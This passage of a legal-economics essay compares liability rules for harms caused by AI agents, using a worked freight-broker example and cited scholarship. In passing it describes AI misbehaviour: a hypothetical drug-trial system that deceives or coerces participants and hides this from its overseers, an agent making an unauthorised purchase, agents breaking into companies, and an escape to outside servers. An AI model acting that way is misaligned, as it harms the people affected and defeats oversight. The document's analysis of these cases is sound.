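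A presumption can also be unfair. If the recording system failed for a day, the broker might owe $100,000 for a mistake by somebody else's worker. And if the agent's supplier holds the only logs, penalising the broker for missing logs would not make the supplier more careful. Yao avoids this problem by penalising whoever controlled the logging. He recognises that the party most likely to face a claim often controls the main evidence, so standard formats and secure storage are important.

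### When one agent instructs another

Causation gets harder to prove when agents delegate to other agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The bots can't be sued, and the user can say he asked only for a report.

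Mukherjee and Chang propose graphing how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected one another. A court would also examine each system's goals, predictive abilities and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. This would help the court trace fault back to the humans who made the relevant choices.

Strict deployer liability would make much of this unnecessary. The copyright owner would need the links in the graph to show that CreatorBot had launched the ScraperBots and that the user had put CreatorBot to work, but it wouldn't need to show that the user could have foreseen the copying.

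The links are harder to establish when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the broker's agent asks a trucking company's agent to collect the salmon, and that agent gives instructions to the cold store's agent. If only the broker keeps a log, the exporter has evidence only about the broker, which may make the broker the easiest of the three companies to sue. A presumption against companies without logs would remove this disadvantage of keeping records. If two companies had no logs, the court would still need a way to divide the loss.

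Logs would also be useful after the exporter had received its money. Yao suggests checking whether a human set the agent's overall goal, whether the harmful step served that goal, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether it asked for confirmation before doing something risky. The broker could use the answers to recover some of its payment from the developer or the trucking company. These checks don't help a victim who can't identify any deployer.

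### What lawsuits reveal

Doctors have sometimes lobbied for strict liability instead of negligence, even though it would make them pay more often. Jacob and Shapira suggest in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that this is because insurance covers the damages but can't restore a doctor's reputation after a trial about his competence.

In a negligence case, the court examines what the defendant knew, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how it compares with its competitors. A strict liability case can end once the victim has proved the harm and its cause. A single negligence case might reveal that a driver was watching films at the wheel, but under strict liability the public may need to see many accidents before it can recognise that he is dangerous. Jacob and Shapira conclude that negligence can reduce risky activity after all, because customers leave firms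 that lawsuits expose as careless.

They cite some evidence that customers respond to findings of negligence. After courts found obstetricians negligent, those doctors treated fewer private patients and more patients whose care the government paid for. Lawsuits can also inform journalists and regulators. The *Chicago Tribune* used documents from lawsuits to expose dangerous cribs and car seats, even though the cases had settled. A West Virginia farmer's suit against DuPont uncovered internal documents about C8, a toxic chemical the company had released for decades. The suit helped push the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate C8.

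Car recalls provide similar evidence. Jacob and Shapira report that GM had known about its faulty ignition switches for years before lawsuits by victims' families prompted regulators to act. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations helped start recalls. Reynolds favours requiring victims to compare a design's risks with its benefits, because they then have to hire engineers to examine the car.

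These examples show that lawsuits can uncover dangers, but they are weaker evidence that strict liability would have kept those dangers hidden. The farmer sued DuPont for private nuisance, or interference with the use of land, which doesn't always require proof of carelessness. Defendants can also pay to keep information private. Jacob and Shapira cite an Israeli study in which malpractice settlements were larger than court awards for similar accidents, and suggest that defendants were paying to protect their reputations. The most damaging information may therefore be the least likely to come out at trial.

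The argument also works less well for outsiders. Jacob and Shapira accept that people hit by a train can't punish the railway by taking their business elsewhere. The salmon exporter is in the same position, and the broker's customers may not care much about the exporter's loss.

Ramakrishnan sees some force in the argument for negligence but objects to making injured people with good claims face extra expense and uncertainty to inform the public. He also doubts that victims need to be forced to investigate. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and such allegations can increase what a jury awards. Jacob and Shapira acknowledge that punitive damages would give victims a reason to look for similar evidence under strict liability.

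Even a simple count of accidents may be more informative about AI agents than about drivers, because many companies use the same agent. A developer with 1,000 customers could quickly tell a 2 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. A public record of claims that named the agent would let everyone else do the same without examining how careful the developer had been, though it would be much less informative about any one broker.

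*An Information-Production Theory of Contract Law* (Shapira, Jacob and Kaplan, 2024) finds that strict liability for broken contracts can also reveal which companies promise too much. If a developer guaranteed a 1 percent accident rate and delivered 2 percent, a successful claim by one broker would warn the others, even if the developer had tried hard to keep its promise.

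## Which other liability rules might do better?

Each of the main alternatives is better than strict deployer liability in some respects and worse in others. A fault-based rule that makes fault easier to prove keeps more agents in use, and developer liability works better when the deployer is too poor to pay damages. Any liability rule probably needs to be combined with safety regulation to address the largest risks.

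| Rule | Care | Amount of use | If the deployer is poor | What an outsider must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deployer liability | Right, including precautions that courts can't see | Falls, sometimes too far | Works badly | The agent caused the harm |
| Negligence, with a malfunction as evidence of fault | What courts demand | Too high, unless juries often blame careful deployers | Works slightly better | The agent malfunctioned and caused the harm |
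| Developer pays what the deployer can't | Adds the developer's precautions | Falls if fees rise with use | Works well if the developer can see the deployer's care | The agent caused the harm |
| Strict liability for dangerous uses only | As under strict liability, for those uses | Falls only for those uses | Works badly | The agent caused the harm in a listed use |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Adds precautions against catastrophe | Falls for systems that might cause one | Works badly | The cause, and the size of the wider risk |
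| Immunity in return for audits | What the audit demands | Too high | Works badly | The deployer lost its immunity |
| No-fault fund | Depends on who pays in | Depends on who pays in | Works well | An agent caused the harm |
| Safety regulation | A minimum for everyone | Falls if compliance is expensive | Works well if enforced | Nothing |

### Treating a malfunction as evidence of fault

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show what somebody did wrong, which may require an expensive expert. Ramakrishnan would let the victim of a malfunctioning model go before a jury without that evidence. The jury could infer from the model's behavior that the developer was careless, but it wouldn't have to. This is weaker than a presumption of fault, because the burden of proof stays with the victim.

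Many American states already allow a similar inference in product liability cases. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as either an act by a model that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or a violation of a clear safety expectation held by users or outsiders. Confusing two reference numbers is not a crime, but the second definition might help the exporter because a cold store can reasonably expect an agent to name the right pallets.

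He thinks victims need this help because independent experts are scarce. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test powerful models, and those organisations rely on the companies for access. Many of the experts probably still own shares in their old employers.

His proposal covers developers, but courts could apply it to deployers. If the inference raised the exporter's chances of proving carelessness from 50 to 90 percent, the freight broker's checks would be worth buying once it had about $33,000 in assets, rather than $60,000. That threshold is slightly lower than under strict liability.

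Juries would also blame some careful brokers. If they did so after half of the accidents that happened despite checks, a checked batch would cost the broker $4,000, exactly what its fourth batch is worth. If juries made this mistake any more often, the broker would drop that batch, as it does under strict liability.

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that malfunction rules can punish safety measures. Developers tend to write safety goals as absolute prohibitions, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, so a strict liability rule for malfunctions would make the developer pay however carefully it had designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Ramakrishnan's rule has less of this problem because the developer can still show the jury how good its safeguards were. Geistfeld would instead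 ask whether the system was more dangerous than properly warned consumers would expect. This test works for customers, but the exporter never saw a warning, and it would be odd if a warning to the broker weakened the exporter's claim.

Easier proof doesn't help someone whose type of loss isn't covered by the law. If an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company may still spend heavily to find out what happened, and American tort law offers no remedy. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create one against careless developers by borrowing from the federal hacking statute. To support extending negligence to financial losses, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue the fraudster's employer for careless supervision.

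### Making the developer pay too

Joint liability would let the exporter collect its $100,000 from either the broker or the developer. Under back-up liability, the developer would pay only what the broker couldn't. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that developers should bear more liability because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

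*Liability for Robots* proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. The operator pays for accidents caused by its own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. In the freight example, the broker does its $3,000 checks to avoid liability. The developer makes the $500 fix that halves the remaining risk, even if the broker can't see the fix, because it saves the developer $1,000 in expected liability. If the developer charges $1,500 a batch to cover the fix and the remaining accidents, the broker runs three batches and society gains $12,500 a month, compared with $11,000 under strict deployer liability without the fix.

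However, courts would again have to decide whether the broker was careful, and the broker would have no reason to take precautions that courts can't observe. The fee must also rise with use. If the developer charges a flat monthly subscription, the fourth batch adds nothing to the broker's fees, so the broker runs it too.

Back-up liability matters most when the broker is poor. If the broker has $25,000, the developer would owe the other $75,000 after an accident, which averages $7,500 for an unchecked batch and $1,500 for a checked one. If the developer can tell from the logs which batches the broker checked, and charges the broker these amounts, a checked batch costs the broker $5,000 in total and an unchecked one $10,000. The broker then checks its batches and runs three. The developer in effect insures the broker, and unlike an ordinary insurer, it can also improve the agent.

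But the developer saves nothing when a rich broker has fewer accidents. The fix saves the developer $750 for each checked batch that a poor broker runs. If the developer retrains one model for everybody at $500 a batch, brokers this poor must run at least two-thirds of the batches for the savings to cover the cost.

Developers could undo joint liability with standard contracts that require a solvent broker to repay them. Back-up liability, under which the developer pays only when the broker can't, is harder to escape because a bankrupt broker's promise to repay the developer is worth very little.

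The main objection is that developers may stop serving small firms. A developer that can't tell a careful broker from a careless one must charge both the same, and it may prefer customers with more money. It could also leave the market, as DuPont did with implant materials.

### Strict liability for dangerous uses only

Applying strict deployer liability only to the more dangerous agents could keep most of its benefit. In the freight example, moving from negligence to strict liability gains society $1,000 a month with the original checks and $9,000 a month when the checks leave a 6 percent chance of an accident. If each claim costs $20,000 in lawyers and court time, legal costs average $1,200 a month in both versions. Strict liability would then lose society $200 a month for the safer agent but still gain it $7,800 a month for the dangerous one.

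If strict liability applied only to dangerous uses, legislators would have to list those uses, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020. That is difficult for general-purpose agents, because a company could use the same subscription to move bricks and control industrial refrigeration on the same day. Companies would also try to describe their uses so that they fell outside the list.

Weil would limit strict liability to powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands, and compares creating them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

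These analogies have weaknesses. People understand and rarely dispute the dangers of dynamite and tigers, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A tiger's owner also gets most of the benefit from keeping it, while a powerful model might help many people who pay its developer nothing. Hong Wu argues more generally in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling an activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability. Wu prefers fault-based liability because it allows a fuller assessment of what each party did.

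One common reply to Weil is that AI, unlike dynamite, is autonomous. This reply works less well against the comparison with a tiger, which also acts on its own and can hurt people despite its owner's precautions. Expert disagreement about the risks matters more for extinction than for hacking, now that agents have broken into several companies. The most serious difference from dynamite and tigers is that AI benefits outsiders, which affects how much of the activity society should want.

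These arguments have little bearing on the freight broker, because it didn't create the model and its agent's accidents are neither hard to understand nor very large. A court could accept all of Weil's analogies for developers and still apply negligence to most deployers.

### Damages above the actual harm

Shavell's basic model sets damages equal to the harm. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, explain why higher damages can be better. They model semi-autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, in which a mistake by either the AI or its human user can hurt somebody else. The AI also brings a risk of harm too large for anyone to be made to pay in full. Companies that pay only for ordinary accidents can therefore make their products too autonomous. Raising damages for those accidents above the actual harm discourages this, and can benefit society even if it also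 reduces research and development.

Suppose that, in the freight example, every batch also carries a 1.5 in a million chance that the agent disables a port's computers and causes $1 billion of harm, whether or not anyone checks its messages. That adds $1,500 of expected harm a batch, almost none of which the broker would pay. A checked batch now costs society $6,500, so the broker should run only two batches, but it would still profit from a third under strict liability for ordinary accidents. If courts awarded $175,000 for each $100,000 load of salmon, a checked batch would also cost the broker $6,500, and it would drop the third.

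Higher damages for salmon would not make the broker protect the port, though. Suppose limiting the agent's access would cost $500 a batch and halve the chance of the disaster, but would not prevent any freight mistakes. The limit would prevent $750 of expected harm a batch but save the broker almost nothing.

The same difficulty arises with research into reducing AI's risks. Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of research when the research reduces AI's risks in general, but can't fully do so when it targets only the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better in that case.

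When presenting the model at a seminar, Hua (2024) noted that the best liability for the AI differs from the best liability for its human user even when both cause the same loss. This complicates the case for putting dispatchers and agents under one rule. A dispatcher's mistake, such as misreading a label, is also unlikely to cause harm as large as a port shutdown within hours.

### Weil's damages for near misses

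Weil wants damages to give companies an incentive to reduce extreme risks. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. He would therefore add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, and instead of telling its overseers, it deceives or coerces some people into taking part. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The harm is small enough for damages to cover, but the case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal.

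In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates each victim's punitive damages, S, as

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or deployed the system. Cₚ is the victim's ordinary damages, and Cₜ is the total ordinary damages that the company should have expected to cause. Eₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk by 10 percent, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average value of this measure across all the injuries.

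Suppose the drug-trial system had a one in 4,000 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, so N is $50 million, and was certain to do $10 million of ordinary harm. One patient suffered $200,000 of that ordinary harm, or 2 percent, and her injury is twice as closely connected to the catastrophe as the average injury. She receives $200,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages.

The salmon exporter would get little or nothing extra, because teaching an agent to read labels does nothing to prevent catastrophes. The escape that ended in Hugging Face's servers is a more plausible near miss.

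The size of the punitive damages depends heavily on how courts measure Cₜ, the ordinary damages expected before release. If only one in ten systems like this ever hurt a patient, Cₜ would be $1 million, not $10 million. The formula would then require $500 million in punitive damages from the one company whose system did harm, which averages to the correct $50 million per company. But Weil suggests that courts could mostly look at how much harm a system actually did. Cₜ would then stay at $10 million, and companies would on average pay for only a tenth of the risk.

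Punitive awards must therefore be very large when near misses are rare. Weil points out that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. At that ratio, the award for each near miss would be $200 million for a $200 billion catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would be $20 billion, four times the assets of the developer in Ramakrishnan's example.

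Companies might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Under the formula, a company that reduces the ordinary harm still owes the same total punitive damages, but one that eliminates it owes nothing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this is a problem and says the formula must put heavy weight on the connection between the injury and the larger risk. Somebody would have to measure that connection, along with N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so, but acknowledges that this needs more work.

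Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could use punitive damages this way. Doing so would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional, and injuries that reliably signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. He expects estimates to vary so much from court to court that companies might prefer spending on lawyers to spending on safety.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run and, in return, cover disasters that private insurers can't. The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fees could fund safety research.

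Trout's fee has a considerable advantage in that it can be charged before anyone is hurt. But he acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The method would also suit a few large developers much better than thousands of freight brokers.

### Immunity in return for audits

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes another approach, which gives companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for independent audits and public disclosures. The hope is that companies will be more open about dangers if disclosure can't lead to a lawsuit. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants policymakers to explore combining this with ordinary liability and compensation schemes.

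Suppose a strictly liable broker could gain immunity by spending $3,000 a batch on checks and $500 a batch on an audit. A rich broker would accept and run four batches, because each would cost it only $3,500. Society's net gain would be $8,000 a month, less than under either negligence or strict liability without the audit. A broker with less than $35,000 would skip both the checks and the audit, because immunity is worth little to a company that can't pay damages.

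This comparison leaves out what other companies could learn from the audits. It also assumes that courts would know what due care was without an audit standard. If they didn't, a clear standard could produce better checks than a vague negligence rule, and victims and deployers would have less to argue about.

The main objection is that a company has no financial reason to do more than the auditor asks, while its victims bear the remaining loss. Haykel describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission in February 2025. OpenAI had built a safeguard to prevent such purchases. An auditor could have confirmed that the safeguard existed without discovering that it would fail.

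Ramakrishnan suggests rewarding openness without taking away victims' claims. Legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully harms someone and fails to disclose the incident or to hire competent, independent investigators. A developer that did both would still compensate the victim but avoid the extra damages.

### Paying victims from a fund

A no-fault scheme pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a federal version for some AI harms, modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would award fixed benefits, and people with covered injuries would lose the right to sue under state law. He thinks businesses should bear these costs when, among other conditions, the remaining accidents are insurable and customers have little incentive to protect themselves, for example because health insurers don't charge them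 more for using risky AI products.

The effect on deployers depends on who pays into the fund. If taxpayers pay and nobody can sue the broker, the broker behaves as it would without liability. If all brokers pay the same charge per batch, the fund works like an insurer that can't see their checks, and the broker runs one unchecked batch. A broker has a reason to check only if its charge falls when it takes more care.

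Unlike any liability rule, a fund could pay the exporter even if the exporter never learned whose agent had ruined the salmon. But the officials would need a way to establish that an agent was responsible, and fixed benefits suit freight badly. If the schedule allowed $40,000 for a spoiled load, the exporter would still lose $60,000.

### Safety rules alongside liability

Regulation can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares regulation with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. The broker knows its freight better than a regulator does, and inspecting every broker would be expensive. Both facts favour liability. But some brokers can't pay, and others leave no evidence of what their agents did,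 which favours regulation. Shavell concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct restrictions, while liability can be the main control on the ordinary accidents that tort law deals with.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both liability and safety regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation alone doesn't reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator has imperfect information. Liability alone doesn't either, because some injurers can't pay or never face a lawsuit.

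Suppose one broker moves salmon worth $100,000 a load and another moves timber worth $10,000 a load. For $300 a batch, either can buy software that makes an agent stop when two reference numbers nearly match, which cuts the chance of losing a load from 10 percent to 6 percent. The software is worth buying even for timber, because it prevents $400 of expected harm. But a salmon broker with only $5,000 can't lose more than that, so the software would save it only $200 and it wouldn't buy it. A regulation requiring this broker to use the software would prevent $4,000 of expected harm per batch.

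Having an employee check messages for $3,000 a batch could then cut the risk to 2 percent. A regulator that required this of everyone would make the timber broker spend $3,000 to prevent another $400 of harm. Strict liability leaves the decision to the brokers. A salmon broker that can pay for its accidents buys the checks because they save it $4,000, and the timber broker doesn't. The regulation sets a minimum for firms that can't pay for their accidents, and liability encourages the others to do more where it is worthwhile.

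Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers, now also thinks regulation is urgent. In 2024 he argued that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he says these capabilities are now emerging. Liability can discourage developers from investigating such dangers, and it gives them too little reason to prevent harm that would bankrupt them.

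The prospect of a ruinous judgment can make a company more reckless. Suppose a broker with $100,000 spoils a load and expects to lose the lawsuit. Until the court decides, it has almost nothing to lose from a second accident, so it may stop checking messages and take on as much work as possible. Ramakrishnan fears that an AI developer facing such a judgment might race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive. He thinks negligence reduces this risk somewhat, because the company might still win its case and further recklessness could turn the jury against it.

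Weil is more sceptical of regulation. He argues that regulators can write safety rules for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make the plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI systems safe. Developers know most about their own models, and he wants liability to make them use that knowledge.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is less persuasive against the kind of regulation Ramakrishnan wants, which would require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts examine the results. A regulator can impose those requirements without knowing the answer in advance.

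In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also accepts that liability is poorly suited to providing public goods such as safety research, whose benefits are shared with competitors. He adds that nobody would have a claim if AI systems spread misinformation during an election. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval for advanced AI systems, much as new medicines need it. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that there will be some warnings before a catastrophe, but nobody knows how many to expect.
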